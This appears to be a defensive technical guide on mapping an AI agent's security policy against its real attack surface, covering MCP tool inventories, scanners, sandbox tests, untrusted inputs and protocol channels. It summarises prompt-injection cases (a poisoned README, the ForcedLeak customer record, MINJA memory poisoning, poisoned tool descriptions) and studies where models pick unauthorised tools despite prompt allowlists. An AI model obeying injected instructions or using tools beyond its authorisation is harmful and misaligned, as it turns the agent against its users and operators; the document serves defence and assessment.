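# Comparing an AI agent's security policy with its actual attack surface

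## What a policy, an attack surface and a gap are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on their results. Agents answer mail, edit files, query databases and move money. A security policy determines which actions an agent may take. What it can actually do also depends on which tools someone has connected, what text outsiders can put in front of the model, and whether every action passes a check. Comparing the policy with the attack surface means listing what the agent exposes, working out what the policy permits, and finding where they differ. Security engineers have long done this for operating systems and servers, and most of the concepts come from that work.

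### The agent, its tools and its inputs

According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code runs a loop in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools and receives the results, repeating until the task is complete. A tool is a function the agent can call, with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies its arguments. The model only produces text. Software around the model extracts the tool's name and arguments from that text and runs the function, and a defender can put a check in this software. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output the system must validate before anything runs.

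Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language-model applications to outside data and services. A client inside the application requests a list of the server's tools with `tools/list` and runs one with `tools/call`. Each tool definition the server returns contains a name, description and input schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). It may also contain annotations about how the tool behaves, which clients must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. At that time, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, so any description of an MCP deployment needs to include a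 version number.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how servers offer tools and how clients call them, but it does not define which calls are acceptable. The specification's overview states that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles, and it leaves consent and access control to application developers.

Untrusted input is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator can write, such as an incoming email, a web page or a file in a public code repository. Prompt injection means instructions hidden in such input, which the model may follow as if they came from its user. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular project whose README file contains an attacker's instruction. The agent reads the file as part of the job and then runs the attacker's program with its shell tool. Dehghantanha calls this indirect prompt injection,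 and uses "direct" for hostile text that an attacker types to the agent. The survey advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Under that assumption, security can't rely on the model's judgement and depends on which actions the rest of the system would allow.

### The policy and the point where it applies

The policy configuration is the set of machine-enforced rules, defaults and modes that determine which of the agent's actions go ahead. A mode is a setting that changes how the rules apply, such as whether a person must approve each call. A line in the prompt asking the model to avoid large refunds is not part of the configuration, because it works only if the model complies. A configuration can be a short file, as in *Kairos* (2026), a system that places a monitor between an agent and the outside world. The file declares the trusted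 and sensitive sources, lists the parties with their clearances, and adds a few rules.

No list of rules anticipates everything, so a policy also needs a default decision for when no rule matches. The hardened version of the system in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) blocks unknown tools, which is a deny default. An allow default would let them run. Some systems use a separate procedure to decide cases the rules don't cover. *Kairos* does this for parties that the policy does not name, and *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for software-engineering agents, has a second language model judge whether requests outside its fixed profile are necessary and safe. The result is still allow or deny, but it can't be predicted from the rules alone.

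The enforcement point is where software checks an action against the policy before the action happens. *AgentBouncer* intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. Terminology varies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for observing and evaluating an action, usually without delaying the agent, and reserves "enforcement" for blocking or altering the action. When comparing policy with reach, a component that only records a refund after the money has gone does not count as an enforcement point.

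The action that runs must also be the same one that was checked. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* handles this with a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved call. The system recomputes the hash just before it invokes the tool and blocks the call if the two hashes differ.

In an operating system, the natural place for such a check is the system calls, the one well-defined interface through which programs reach files and the network. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that agents have no equivalent, because each added skill can bring its own way of reading a file or fetching a page. A check on one of these routes doesn't cover the others.

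### The attack surface

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the attack surface informally, as a way to compare versions of Windows. He picked 17 features that offered likely opportunities for attack, such as open sockets, weak access control lists and enabled guest accounts, then weighted them and added them up. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, extended the list to 20 and described the surface along three dimensions: the processes and data that an attacker targets or uses to reach the target, the channels and protocols that lead to them, and the access rights that apply. They counted opportunities because a count of known bugs misses unknown ones that somebody might exploit. By their measure, a default Windows Server 2003 was far less exposed than its predecessors. Turning on Microsoft's web server raised its score only a little, but had raised the score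 of Windows NT 4.0 dramatically. The scores rank similar systems in the same environment, and a single score means little.

The 20 features came from expert knowledge and the history of attacks on Windows, which made the method hard to repeat elsewhere. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list with a definition. A system's attack surface consists of its entry and exit points (the functions through which data comes in or goes out), its channels, and its untrusted data items (stored data, such as files or database records, that the system shares with a potential attacker). A function that receives outside data only through another function counts as an indirect entry point. This covers many of an agent's tools, since the text of an email passes through the model and can end up in the arguments of almost any later tool call. Manadhata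 and colleagues add that a large surface means an attacker is likely to exploit existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but does not imply that there are many vulnerabilities.

The term "attack surface" has since come to be used more loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a systematic literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, reports that security professionals understand it differently, and the literature on agents is no more consistent. Some papers focus on how an attacker can influence the agent. *Risky-Bench* (2026) defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent's behaviour, given an assumed level of access. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists emails, tickets, web pages, memory entries, tool outputs and logs, and includes attackers who never contact the agent but leave content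 for it to find. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, focus on what the agent can do, counting the tools visible to the model at a given step that can change data, send something or move money.

An agent's attack surface includes the inputs, tools and channels through which an outsider could influence the agent or cause harm through it. One of Iyer and Babu's examples requires both a way to influence the agent and a way to cause harm. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need a tool that sends email. If that tool is visible while the agent reads a hostile message, only a refusal by the model would prevent the message from triggering the tool.

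### Complete mediation and least privilege

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check for authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They asked designers to be sceptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. *AgentBouncer* keeps its second model's decisions for the rest of a run and can extend an approval from one resource to everything under a common parent, so an assessor should examine these shortcuts closely.

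Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs, mainly so that an accident or error does less damage. With agents, deception is also a concern. Iyer and Babu describe agents as confused deputies by construction. A confused deputy is a component that works correctly but that someone else tricks into misusing its authority.

A third principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. They prefer this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a mechanism that grants permission has a fault, it tends to refuse legitimate access, and people quickly complain. A fault in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access that should be refused, which may never be noticed in normal use.

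They did not present these principles as absolute. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should find out whether that trouble is real or unimportant. The same approach suits gaps in an agent's policy, many of which turn out to be harmless.

### Four sets and the effective reach

An action, in what follows, is one concrete event, such as a refund of 40 to a particular customer. Rules often depend on arguments, so a single tool contributes many actions and the policy may permit only some of them. Four sets are enough to describe the position:

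- E is every action the agent could bring about by any route, including the effects of code it runs.
- M is the part of E that passes an enforcement point before it happens.
- P is the actions the rules permit, together with those that an allow default lets through.
- N is the actions the agent's task needs.

(The M in the formal model of Manadhata and colleagues stands for entry and exit points and has nothing to do with this one.)

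The agent's effective reach, R, is the set of all actions it can complete, either because nothing checks them or because the enforcement point checks and permits them.

R = (E \ M) ∪ (M ∩ P)

The backslash means "without", so E \ M is everything in E that is not in M. The same set can be written R = E \ (M \ P), which shows that a policy removes only the actions it both checks and refuses. Suppose an agent could bring about ten actions, eight of them pass the enforcement point, and the policy permits five of the eight. The effective reach is seven, the five permitted actions plus the two unchecked ones, but someone who read only the rules would say five. Adding a deny rule for one of the two unchecked actions leaves the reach at seven, because the enforcement point still doesn't check that action.

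If mediation is complete, M equals E and the reach shrinks to E ∩ P. Guarantees for agents often depend on this condition. Iyer and Babu assume complete mediation in their threat model, where the agent cannot call a tool that the system has withheld. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which routes the actions of many different agents through one policy check, limits its guarantee to the actions that its own wrappers and hooks intercept; any action that bypasses them is in E \ M.

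Once an agent can run code, E contains too many actions to list individually. Assessors instead group actions into classes, such as "any outgoing network request", but a class that is too broad can hide important differences between the actions in it.

### Five kinds of gap

A gap is a difference between what the policy is meant to allow and what the agent can do. Howard and colleagues defined vulnerabilities in much the same way, by subtracting the behaviour a system's designers intend from the behaviour it has:

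Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Beh is the set of all possible executions, each a sequence of states and actions. The second term is hard to determine for an agent because no file contains the full intention. The rules record some of it, the people who run the agent know more, and N is a partial substitute. An assessor can still look for five kinds of gap.

| Kind of gap | Definition |
|---|---|
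| Unchecked actions | E \ M: actions that pass no enforcement point |
| Actions decided only by the default | Actions in M that no rule matches |
| Rules that match nothing | Rules that cover no action in E |
| Harmful combinations | Sequences of steps, each permitted, with a result the policy is meant to forbid |
| Surplus permissions | R \ N: actions within reach that the task does not need |

The kinds of gap overlap. An unchecked action that the task doesn't need is also a surplus permission, even though no rule granted it. If no rule matches an action, the result depends on the policy's default. An allow default adds the action to the effective reach without anyone having decided to include it, while a deny default keeps it out, and at worst the task fails.

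A rule that matches nothing leaves R unchanged. The subtraction above finds only behaviour that exists without being intended, so it misses such a rule. The rule is still worth finding because it does not govern the action its author had in mind.

The four sets hold single actions, so they can't represent combinations of actions. Combinations have to be described as sequences, like the executions of Howard and colleagues. A flow graph helps to find them. Its nodes are tools and data sources, and its edges show where data can pass next. Iyer and Babu give each tool a risk level, but they acknowledge that these levels miss dangerous combinations, because a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with others.

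Researchers studying Android apps called a similar surplus of permissions the permission gap. The reverse case, N \ R, is the set of actions that the task needs but the agent cannot complete. This is a product fault that users will usually report.

### An example agent

Consider an invented case, a retailer's support assistant that answers customers' messages and handles refunds. It has seven tools.

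| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Reads messages sent to the support address |
| `fetch_url` | Retrieves a web page |
| `lookup_customer` | Returns a customer's record |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back to a customer |
| `send_email` | Sends a message to a given address |
| `purge_customer` | Erases a customer's record |
| `run_script` | Runs a script |

The enforcement point receives each tool call, with the tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs. It applies five rules:

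1. Allow `read_inbox`.
2. Allow `lookup_customer`.
3. Allow `issue_refund` only for amounts below 500.
4. Allow `send_email` only to the address on the customer's record.
5. Deny `delete_customer`, which is the old name of `purge_customer`.

The default decision is allow.

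## Listing what the agent exposes: tools, inputs and protocol channels

An assessor can't determine E, the set of actions the agent could bring about, from the one-line descriptions of the retailer's seven tools. For `lookup_customer`, the assessor also needs to know which fields of the record it returns, who can write in them, and what else the program behind the tool can reach. The inventory has four steps: finding the configuration files, querying each server for what it offers, recording the schemas and credentials, and establishing what each tool can actually do. Inputs and the other protocol channels need their own lists because some of them involve no tool call.

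### From configuration files to a list of tools

Many agents list their MCP servers in a configuration file. Each entry contains either the address of a remote server or a command that starts a server on the same machine. A local server usually runs as a separate process and exchanges messages with the client over standard input and output (stdio).

A scanner can find these files for well-known products. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, checks the usual install paths of 13 agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, and lists their MCP servers and skills (written instructions that the agent loads into the model's context). It has no install path to check for an agent that a company built itself, so for the retailer's assistant, the assessor would have to read the application's source code and deployment settings, and ask the team that runs it whether other copies exist.

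The assessor can learn a good deal from the configuration before anything runs. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that parses nine MCP configuration formats. Its rules flag overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, secrets in environment variables, and missing authentication or sandboxing. Bandit and Semgrep, the general-purpose code scanners used for comparison, treat the same files as opaque data. The assessor should also record each server's exact command, arguments and version, and note any version set to `latest`. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which reports on a white paper by the security vendor Noma, such a server fetches new package versions every time the agent loads. The inventory may then describe code that the agent no longer runs.

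To connect to a local server, a scanner has to start it, which runs someone else's code. Snyk warns that Agent Scan executes the commands in the configuration files it scans. In an interactive scan, it shows the command for each server and asks for consent before running it. If the user declines, the server doesn't start and the scan provides no information about its tools. Snyk recommends scanning third-party configurations in a container or a disposable virtual machine. Agent Scan also sends tool names, descriptions and skills to Snyk for analysis, which an organisation with confidential internal tools may not want.

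Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, every server must answer a `server/discover` request with its identity, capabilities and supported protocol versions, according to the protocol's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The capabilities show which lists a client can request: `tools/list` for tools, `resources/list` for data and `prompts/list` for message templates. The revision also removed the handshake that opened connections between older clients and servers, so an inventory script that covers both older and newer servers needs to support both the handshake and `server/discover`.

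The Model Context Protocol allows a server to vary its response to `tools/list` with the authorisation on the request, for example by returning only the tools that the caller's granted scopes permit. An assessor who connects with a personal administrator account may therefore see tools the agent lacks, and one who connects without credentials may miss tools it has. It is safest to connect with the agent's own credentials, in a test environment if there is one. Clients may also cache the list for a period the server suggests, so the assessor should request a fresh copy.

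For each tool, the record should contain the server, the tool's name, its full description, its schema and any annotations. The server is needed because the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends unique tool names only within one server. Two servers can both offer a tool called `search`, and a rule that mentions only `search` could apply to either. Agent Audit's `inspect` command compares names across servers to find identical or similarly spelled ones. It also searches the descriptions for hidden instructions. Neither check requires calling a tool.

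By default, a tool without annotations is assumed to be able to change data, possibly destructively, and to interact with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many servers omit annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. In the inventory, a missing annotation should be marked as unknown and treated as the worst case.

Credentials appear in configuration files, environment variables and source code. Agent Audit searches for them with more than 40 patterns and discards strings with too little randomness to be real keys. When it finds a key, the assessor still has to work out which account the key belongs to and what that account may do. Suppose `issue_refund` uses a payment provider's key that also permits transfers to any bank account. Any code that can read the key can then make those transfers, regardless of the refund tool's schema. Noma's paper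 suggests three more questions, listed by Help Net Security: whether the agent shares an identity with others, whether its credentials cover only the task, and whether they expire.

### Establishing what a tool can do

The server's author writes each tool's description, and MCP has no mechanism that ensures that it matches the code. A local server typically runs with all the file permissions of the user who started it, even if the description implies narrower access. The client may ask the user to approve a call, but the approval covers the arguments shown on the screen and doesn't restrict the process that receives them.

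The upper bound on a tool's capability is everything that the process's account, credentials and network access allow, and the lower bound is what somebody has seen the tool do. Code review and testing narrow the gap between them. When they can't, the upper bound is the safer entry for E, because an action wrongly left out of the inventory may go unexamined, while one wrongly included only requires some extra checking.

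#### Reading the code

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover thousands of servers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from one marketplace and searched it for calls to functions that use sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 servers, system functions (such as those that start other programs) in 1,237, file functions in 613 and functions that handle memory directly in 25. One of their examples, a widely used plugin for publishing blog posts, starts other programs and copies files without restriction, neither of which a reader would guess from its purpose.

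These figures count what appears in source code, so they may include network functions that no tool ever reaches. They also leave out third-party libraries, where a server may do much of its file and network access. For a single server, the method gives a list of leads to follow up.

Agent Audit also uses taint analysis, which follows data from where it enters a program to where it could do damage. The scanner treats function parameters as untrusted and reports a problem if they reach an operation such as running a command or querying a database. It assigns the finding lower confidence if the code cleans the data on the way, and higher confidence if the agent can call the function as a tool.

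Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 and raised none. They built the benchmark themselves, and 10 of the 42 vulnerabilities concern MCP configurations, which Semgrep doesn't cover, so the margin partly reflects the scanners' different scopes. The taint analysis also stops at function boundaries, so it can't trace a tool's argument into a helper function that runs the command. The scanner mainly supports Python and checks JavaScript and TypeScript only for suspicious text patterns.

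#### Running the server in a sandbox

Dynamic analysis runs an MCP server and records what it does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) combines it with static analysis in a toolkit called mcp-sec-audit. The static pass matches keywords and patterns in source code and tool descriptions. The dynamic pass starts the server in a container and sends its tools a range of hostile inputs, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records the programs the server starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.

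They tried both passes on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The dynamic pass flagged all nine. The static pass flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it doesn't support, so its misses are little evidence about static analysis in general. But they show how an inventory can go wrong in practice, because a scanner that can't read a server's language gives it a risk score of 0.0, which looks like a clean result.

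The perfect dynamic score also needs to be read with caution. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have detected behaviour they share, such as reading files and opening connections at start-up, rather than the flaws themselves. All nine servers were vulnerable by design, so the experiment can't show how often the toolkit would flag a harmless one. The recordings are still useful as evidence of capability, because a server that opened a network connection in the sandbox can open one. But a sandbox can't prove that a tool lacks an ability, because a different input might have triggered it.

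#### Testing effects against a tool's scope

Neither approach settles whether an access is out of bounds. A general file tool that reads a user's documents is doing its job, but a Git tool that returns a private key isn't. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, test for this difference and call the fault filesystem capability laundering. Their definition compares two sets. Reach(t) contains every file read or write that a tool t can perform when an outsider influences its arguments. B(t; d) contains the reads and writes that the tool's name, description and schema justify in a particular deployment d, including the folder that the operator chose as the workspace. A tool has the fault if

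Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)

which means that at least one access within reach lies outside what the tool's definition and deployment justify. Reach(t) is the part of E that belongs to one tool and concerns files.

B is the harder set to determine, because an MCP tool definition has no field for the files a tool may touch. Their system, MCP-FSD, estimates it from the launch command, the parameters that contain file paths, the description and the source code. A language model drafts a list of permitted paths, and the system adds those the server needs in order to run. It then places a fake credential outside the estimated scope and a harmless file inside it, and runs three tests:

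1. Without a sandbox, it makes a call aimed at the fake credential. The contents must appear in the response.
2. In a sandbox that enforces the estimated scope, an ordinary request for the harmless file must still succeed.
3. In the same sandbox, the call from the first test must no longer return the credential.

The second test rules out a scope so narrow that the tool couldn't do its work.

The study began with 21,097 listings from nine registries. Only 7,222 were local open-source servers that the team could try to start, and 4,806 reached the final classification. Of these, 2,131 had some ability to handle files, including 787 (16.4% of the 4,806) that were categorized as something other than file access. Those 787 are candidates for a closer look, though a server in this group could have a legitimate reason to handle files, such as storing an agent's notes on disk.

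The three tests confirmed 150 cases. Each case is a tool paired with an estimated scope, and the team tested only selected candidates, so dividing 150 by 4,806 would not give the share of faulty servers. The evidence for individual cases is strong, since in 136 of them the exact text of the fake credential came back in the first test but not in the third. The estimated scopes are weaker because Huang and colleagues did not measure their accuracy, and an estimate that is too strict would turn legitimate access into a finding.

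One confirmed leak was in Anthropic's own Git server. Its `git_add` tool, which prepares files for saving in a repository, accepted files from outside that repository, and a later request to show the prepared changes returned those files' contents. An assessor who tested each tool separately would have missed the leak, because `git_add` returned no file contents. Version 2026.1.14 of the server rejects paths outside the repository.

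The method also requires starting the server, which worked for 86.3% of the Python servers but only 11.9% of the Rust servers. Because the main test looks for leaked text in a response, it can miss a tool that writes where it shouldn't. The team had to examine the file system to confirm one further case, in which a tool could create a file outside its storage folder.

For the retailer's assistant, the effort can vary by tool. `run_script` needs no elaborate testing, because a tool that runs arbitrary scripts can do anything its account can do. `fetch_url` is worth testing in a sandbox, where the assessor can see whether it reaches addresses on the company's internal network. `lookup_customer` probably runs one database query, and reading that query will be quicker than testing the tool.

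### Listing the inputs

The tools show what an agent can do, and the inputs show who might influence it. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, classified the attacks in 74 papers by the point where they enter the agent. Their eight entry points make a good checklist:

- the user's query
- the system prompt
- documents that the agent retrieves from a knowledge base
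- tool responses
- observations of the environment, such as a web page, a screenshot or the state of a file system
- persistent memory
- messages from other agents
- reflection output, which is the agent's own assessment of its work, fed back to the model

The user's query and the system prompt together account for 56.8% of the attacks. Tool responses are an entry point in 24 papers, environment observations in 20, retrieved documents in 17, messages between agents in 5 and reflection output in none. These counts overlap because a paper can cover more than one entry point.

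These numbers are a poor guide to risk. Shahriar and colleagues point out that researchers may favour the conversation with the user because they can study it without setting up tools, memory or a second agent. Of the 25 papers with benchmarks that Shahriar and colleagues examined, one covers persistent memory and none covers messages between agents. A small number of published attacks on an input is no reason to drop it from the list.

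The most important thing to record about each input is who can write to it. Anyone with an email address can write to the inbox that the retailer's assistant reads, and anyone with a website can write what `fetch_url` returns. The customer record is easier to overlook because it sits in the company's own database, but customers write part of it if they can edit their own name or delivery instructions. Help Net Security describes an incident known as ForcedLeak, in which malicious instructions entered a Salesforce customer record through a public web form. When an employee asked their company's agent to process that record, the agent followed the instructions.

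It also matters who can write to the agent's memory. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user leads an agent to store misleading records that it later retrieves while serving someone else. The attacker doesn't need direct write access to the memory, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. If users share a memory, the "who can write" column should include all of them.

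Even the system prompt may contain outside text. In some systems an orchestrator, a component that hands out work, rewrites the user's request as a goal and puts it in the agent's system prompt. Models tend to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message, so the text gains trust without anyone having checked it. The assessor should look at the prompt as the model receives it, because the template in the source code won't show the inserted text.

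It also helps to note how long hostile content would remain. In Dehghantanha's taxonomy, an injected prompt lasts for a session, whereas a poisoned document stays in the search index and a poisoned memory entry stays in the agent's memory. The last two can affect users who arrive long after the attacker has left, and removing them requires finding the stored item.

Tool descriptions are also inputs, since the model reads them to decide which tool to call. The MCPTox benchmark placed malicious instructions in the tool metadata of 45 real MCP servers, and Shahriar and colleagues report success rates of up to 72.8%. Searching the descriptions for suspicious words catches only some of these instructions. On 491 samples from the benchmark, the static pass of mcp-sec-audit detected something in 367, or 74.7%. Huang and colleagues also report a detection rate of 100%, but only for samples that contain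 the indicators the toolkit searches for.

#### Skills and instruction files

Skills and the instruction files that coding agents read from a repository, such as `AGENTS.md`, don't clearly belong to any of the eight entry points. Both contain text that the model is supposed to obey. Anyone whose changes a project accepts may have written part of its instruction file, and a developer who opens a stranger's project may load that stranger's instructions.

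An assessor can list these files, but not what they will make the agent do. A program's source code has a fixed set of functions and branches, whereas a skill's effect depends on the model and the rest of the conversation, so nobody can enumerate it in the same way, according to Help Net Security's summary of Noma's argument. An assessor may see from the logs that a skill loaded and that the agent later deleted a file, but can only guess whether the two are linked. Noma sells security products for agents and has an interest in stressing the problem, though its reasoning holds up without its data.

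The agent's tools still limit the damage a skill can do. A skill can change which actions the agent attempts, but the agent can't send an email if nothing connected to it can. The assessor can assume that a skill might lead to any action in E. For each skill, the inventory should record the full text, a hash to reveal later edits, the people who can change it and any scripts that come with it. Scripts need separate attention because any that the agent can run may add actions to E that no listed tool offers.

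### Protocol channels beyond tool calls

In MCP terms, the retailer's enforcement point is a filter on `tools/call` requests. Data and instructions can also travel between client and server in other ways, most of which the filter would not cover.

| Channel | What it carries | Would a filter on tool calls see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Files, database schemas and other data for the model's context | No |
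| Prompts | Message templates that the server writes | No |
| Sampling | A server's request for output from the client's model | Not the request; possibly the answer |
| Elicitation, form mode | A server's question to the user, and the answer | Not the question; possibly the answer |
| Elicitation, URL mode | Whatever the user enters on a web page | No |
| Change notifications | News that a list or a resource has changed | No |
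| Tasks (an extension) | Results of long-running work, and further input to it | Only the call that starts the work |

Resources are data that a server offers for the model's context. The client reads them with `resources/read`, and the application decides when. According to the Model Context Protocol page on resources, an application may let the user choose them or may include them automatically. If a resource has an ordinary web address, the client may fetch it directly from the web, bypassing the MCP server. Servers can also offer templates, which are addresses with blanks to fill in, so a short list of resources may represent a very large amount of data. A filter would cover resource reads only if the application wrapped them in a tool.

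Prompts are message templates that users typically select from a menu or with a slash command. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation on prompts, the user decides when to use a template, but the server defines its contents. A template can include messages in the user's role and can embed resources, so third-party text may reach the model without a tool call and look like something the user wrote.

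Sampling and elicitation requests go from the server to the client. With sampling, the server asks the client's model to generate something. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse such a request. The server can also supply tools for the model to use in its answer. According to the proposal that introduced this option, it lets servers run their own agent loops at the client's expense. The server carries out the steps of these loops, so they might not appear as tool calls from the client.

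Elicitation lets the server ask the user for information. The server may use a form for ordinary details, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification forbids forms for passwords, keys and payment credentials. For those, the server must send the user to a web page, and according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, data entered there never passes through the client. This keeps secrets away from the model, but it also means that a client-side filter can inspect only the page's address, not what the user enters.

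Before the July 2026 revision, a server sent these requests over an open connection. Now it answers the client's original request with a result of type `input_required`, which contains its questions, and the client repeats the original request with the answers attached. If the original request was a tool call, the filter receives that call twice, with the same name and arguments. It can detect the answers only if it also reads the `inputResponses` field, and the questions only if it inspects results as well as requests.

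Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that the client in MCP's official Python kit handles the whole exchange automatically. A filter in the application code above that client may therefore intercept one call where a filter on the network intercepts several. Servers can start the same exchange in response to a request for a resource or a prompt, so sampling and elicitation can happen without any tool call.

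The July revision deprecates sampling, along with roots, a feature that clients use to tell servers which folders to work in. Both will keep working for at least twelve months, so assessors should expect to find them well into 2027. The inventory should record which of these requests the client is set up to answer. Omitting the sampling handler is a simple way to close that channel, because the client then can't fulfil a server's sampling requests.

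Change notifications tell a client that a list of tools, prompts or resources has changed, or that a particular resource has new contents. The client chooses which kinds to receive with a `subscriptions/listen` request. The notifications do little by themselves, but they can cause the client to load new tool descriptions or data into the model's context. A later section covers changing tool lists. The tasks extension is easier to miss. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a server can answer a tool call with a reference to work in progress, and the client then collects the result with `tasks/get` and sends further input with `tasks/update`. A filter's approval of the first call would not cover these later exchanges.

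Organisations that connect to remote servers can check more than tool calls. The current revision requires clients to put the method and the tool name in the headers of each HTTP request, which the Model Context Protocol project presents as a way for gateways to authorise requests without reading their contents. For example, a gateway can refuse every `resources/read` request. The two standard headers don't contain the arguments, so a gateway can't use them alone to enforce a rule like the retailer's limit of 500 on refunds. Local servers that communicate over stdio don't use HTTP, so a network gateway can't inspect their traffic.

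### Messages between agents

Agents can also pass work to other agents, through a framework that runs them together or a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025. Under A2A, an agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents send it messages and tasks. A "skill" in A2A is an advertised ability, not an instruction file of the kind described above.

A filter on tool calls receives the text of these messages if the sending agent delegates through a tool, perhaps one called `ask_billing_agent`, but not if the framework passes messages directly. Either way, the filter doesn't cover what the second agent then does with its own tools and credentials. Those actions belong in the first agent's E, because the first agent can cause them by asking. The assessor therefore needs to make a separate inventory for the second agent and link the two. If another company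 runs the second agent, the assessor may have only its published description.

Messages and replies from other agents are inputs, and agents tend to trust each other. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack in which a hostile agent intercepts and rewrites messages between other agents, with success rates above 70% in most configurations. They also describe a malicious instruction that copies itself from agent to agent. According to Dehghantanha, these kinds of attacks typically depend on weak authentication and a shared message channel open to all. The inventory should therefore record how each agent verifies the sender of a message. It should also trace where the text originally came from, because a trustworthy agent may be passing on the contents of an email.

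## Working out what the policy permits in practice

The set P contains the actions that the policy permits, and finding it requires knowing how the policy engine evaluates the rules as well as reading them. Rule 3 of the retailer's policy allows refunds "only" below 500. In some engines, a rule like this permits small refunds but has no effect on larger ones, so a refund of 600 would match no rule and the allow default would let it through. In others, the rule also refuses larger refunds, as the retailer's enforcement point does. With a real agent, the assessor has to look up how the engine evaluates its rules or test it with a call.

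### Enforced rules and written requests

Some of what people call an agent's policy is text that only the model reads. A team using Claude Code can write "never push to the shared repository" in `CLAUDE.md`, an instruction file loaded at the start of each session, or add a deny rule to a settings file. According to Anthropic, only the deny rule changes what Claude Code allows. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) adds that `CLAUDE.md` reaches the model as a user message, with no guarantee that the model will comply.

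Staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise that "the model is never the control" (Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*). AWS sells a policy engine for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Two independent researchers have tested the claim.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a registry of 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and wrote 200 tasks designed to lead a model to choose a tool it was not authorised to use. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and demands an urgent refund. The model was given between 71 and 182 tools from two domains but was authorised to use tools from only one domain. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorised tool.

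| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Without guidance, nobody had told the models which tools were off limits, so those rates don't measure disobedience. With the allowlist, the prompt named every authorised tool and forbade the rest, and the models still chose a forbidden tool in 8 to 74 of the 200 tasks. The zeros are by design, because a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it and checked again at the time of the call in case the model still named one.

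Uppala also forced the models to call a tool, so they couldn't decline. A follow-up test removed this constraint and used 100 requests that the authorised tools couldn't satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, against 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The 11.5% for Haiku therefore probably overstates the rate in ordinary use. All three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt, so other models and prompts could do much better. But even at a rate of 1%, the agent could still take the forbidden action, so that action would still belong in P.

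*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written rules with an enforced check, using newer coding agents. The rules were in a one-page, 278-word file, and the check was a gate, a model-free filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each faced three boundaries at this service: an endpoint that refused them while a forbidden older route would have worked, a destructive shortcut, and a planted instruction to send away an access token. A fourth boundary, a planted software package, had no gate. Each agent worked with no file, with the rules file plus one rule about the boundary, and with a neutral file of similar length.

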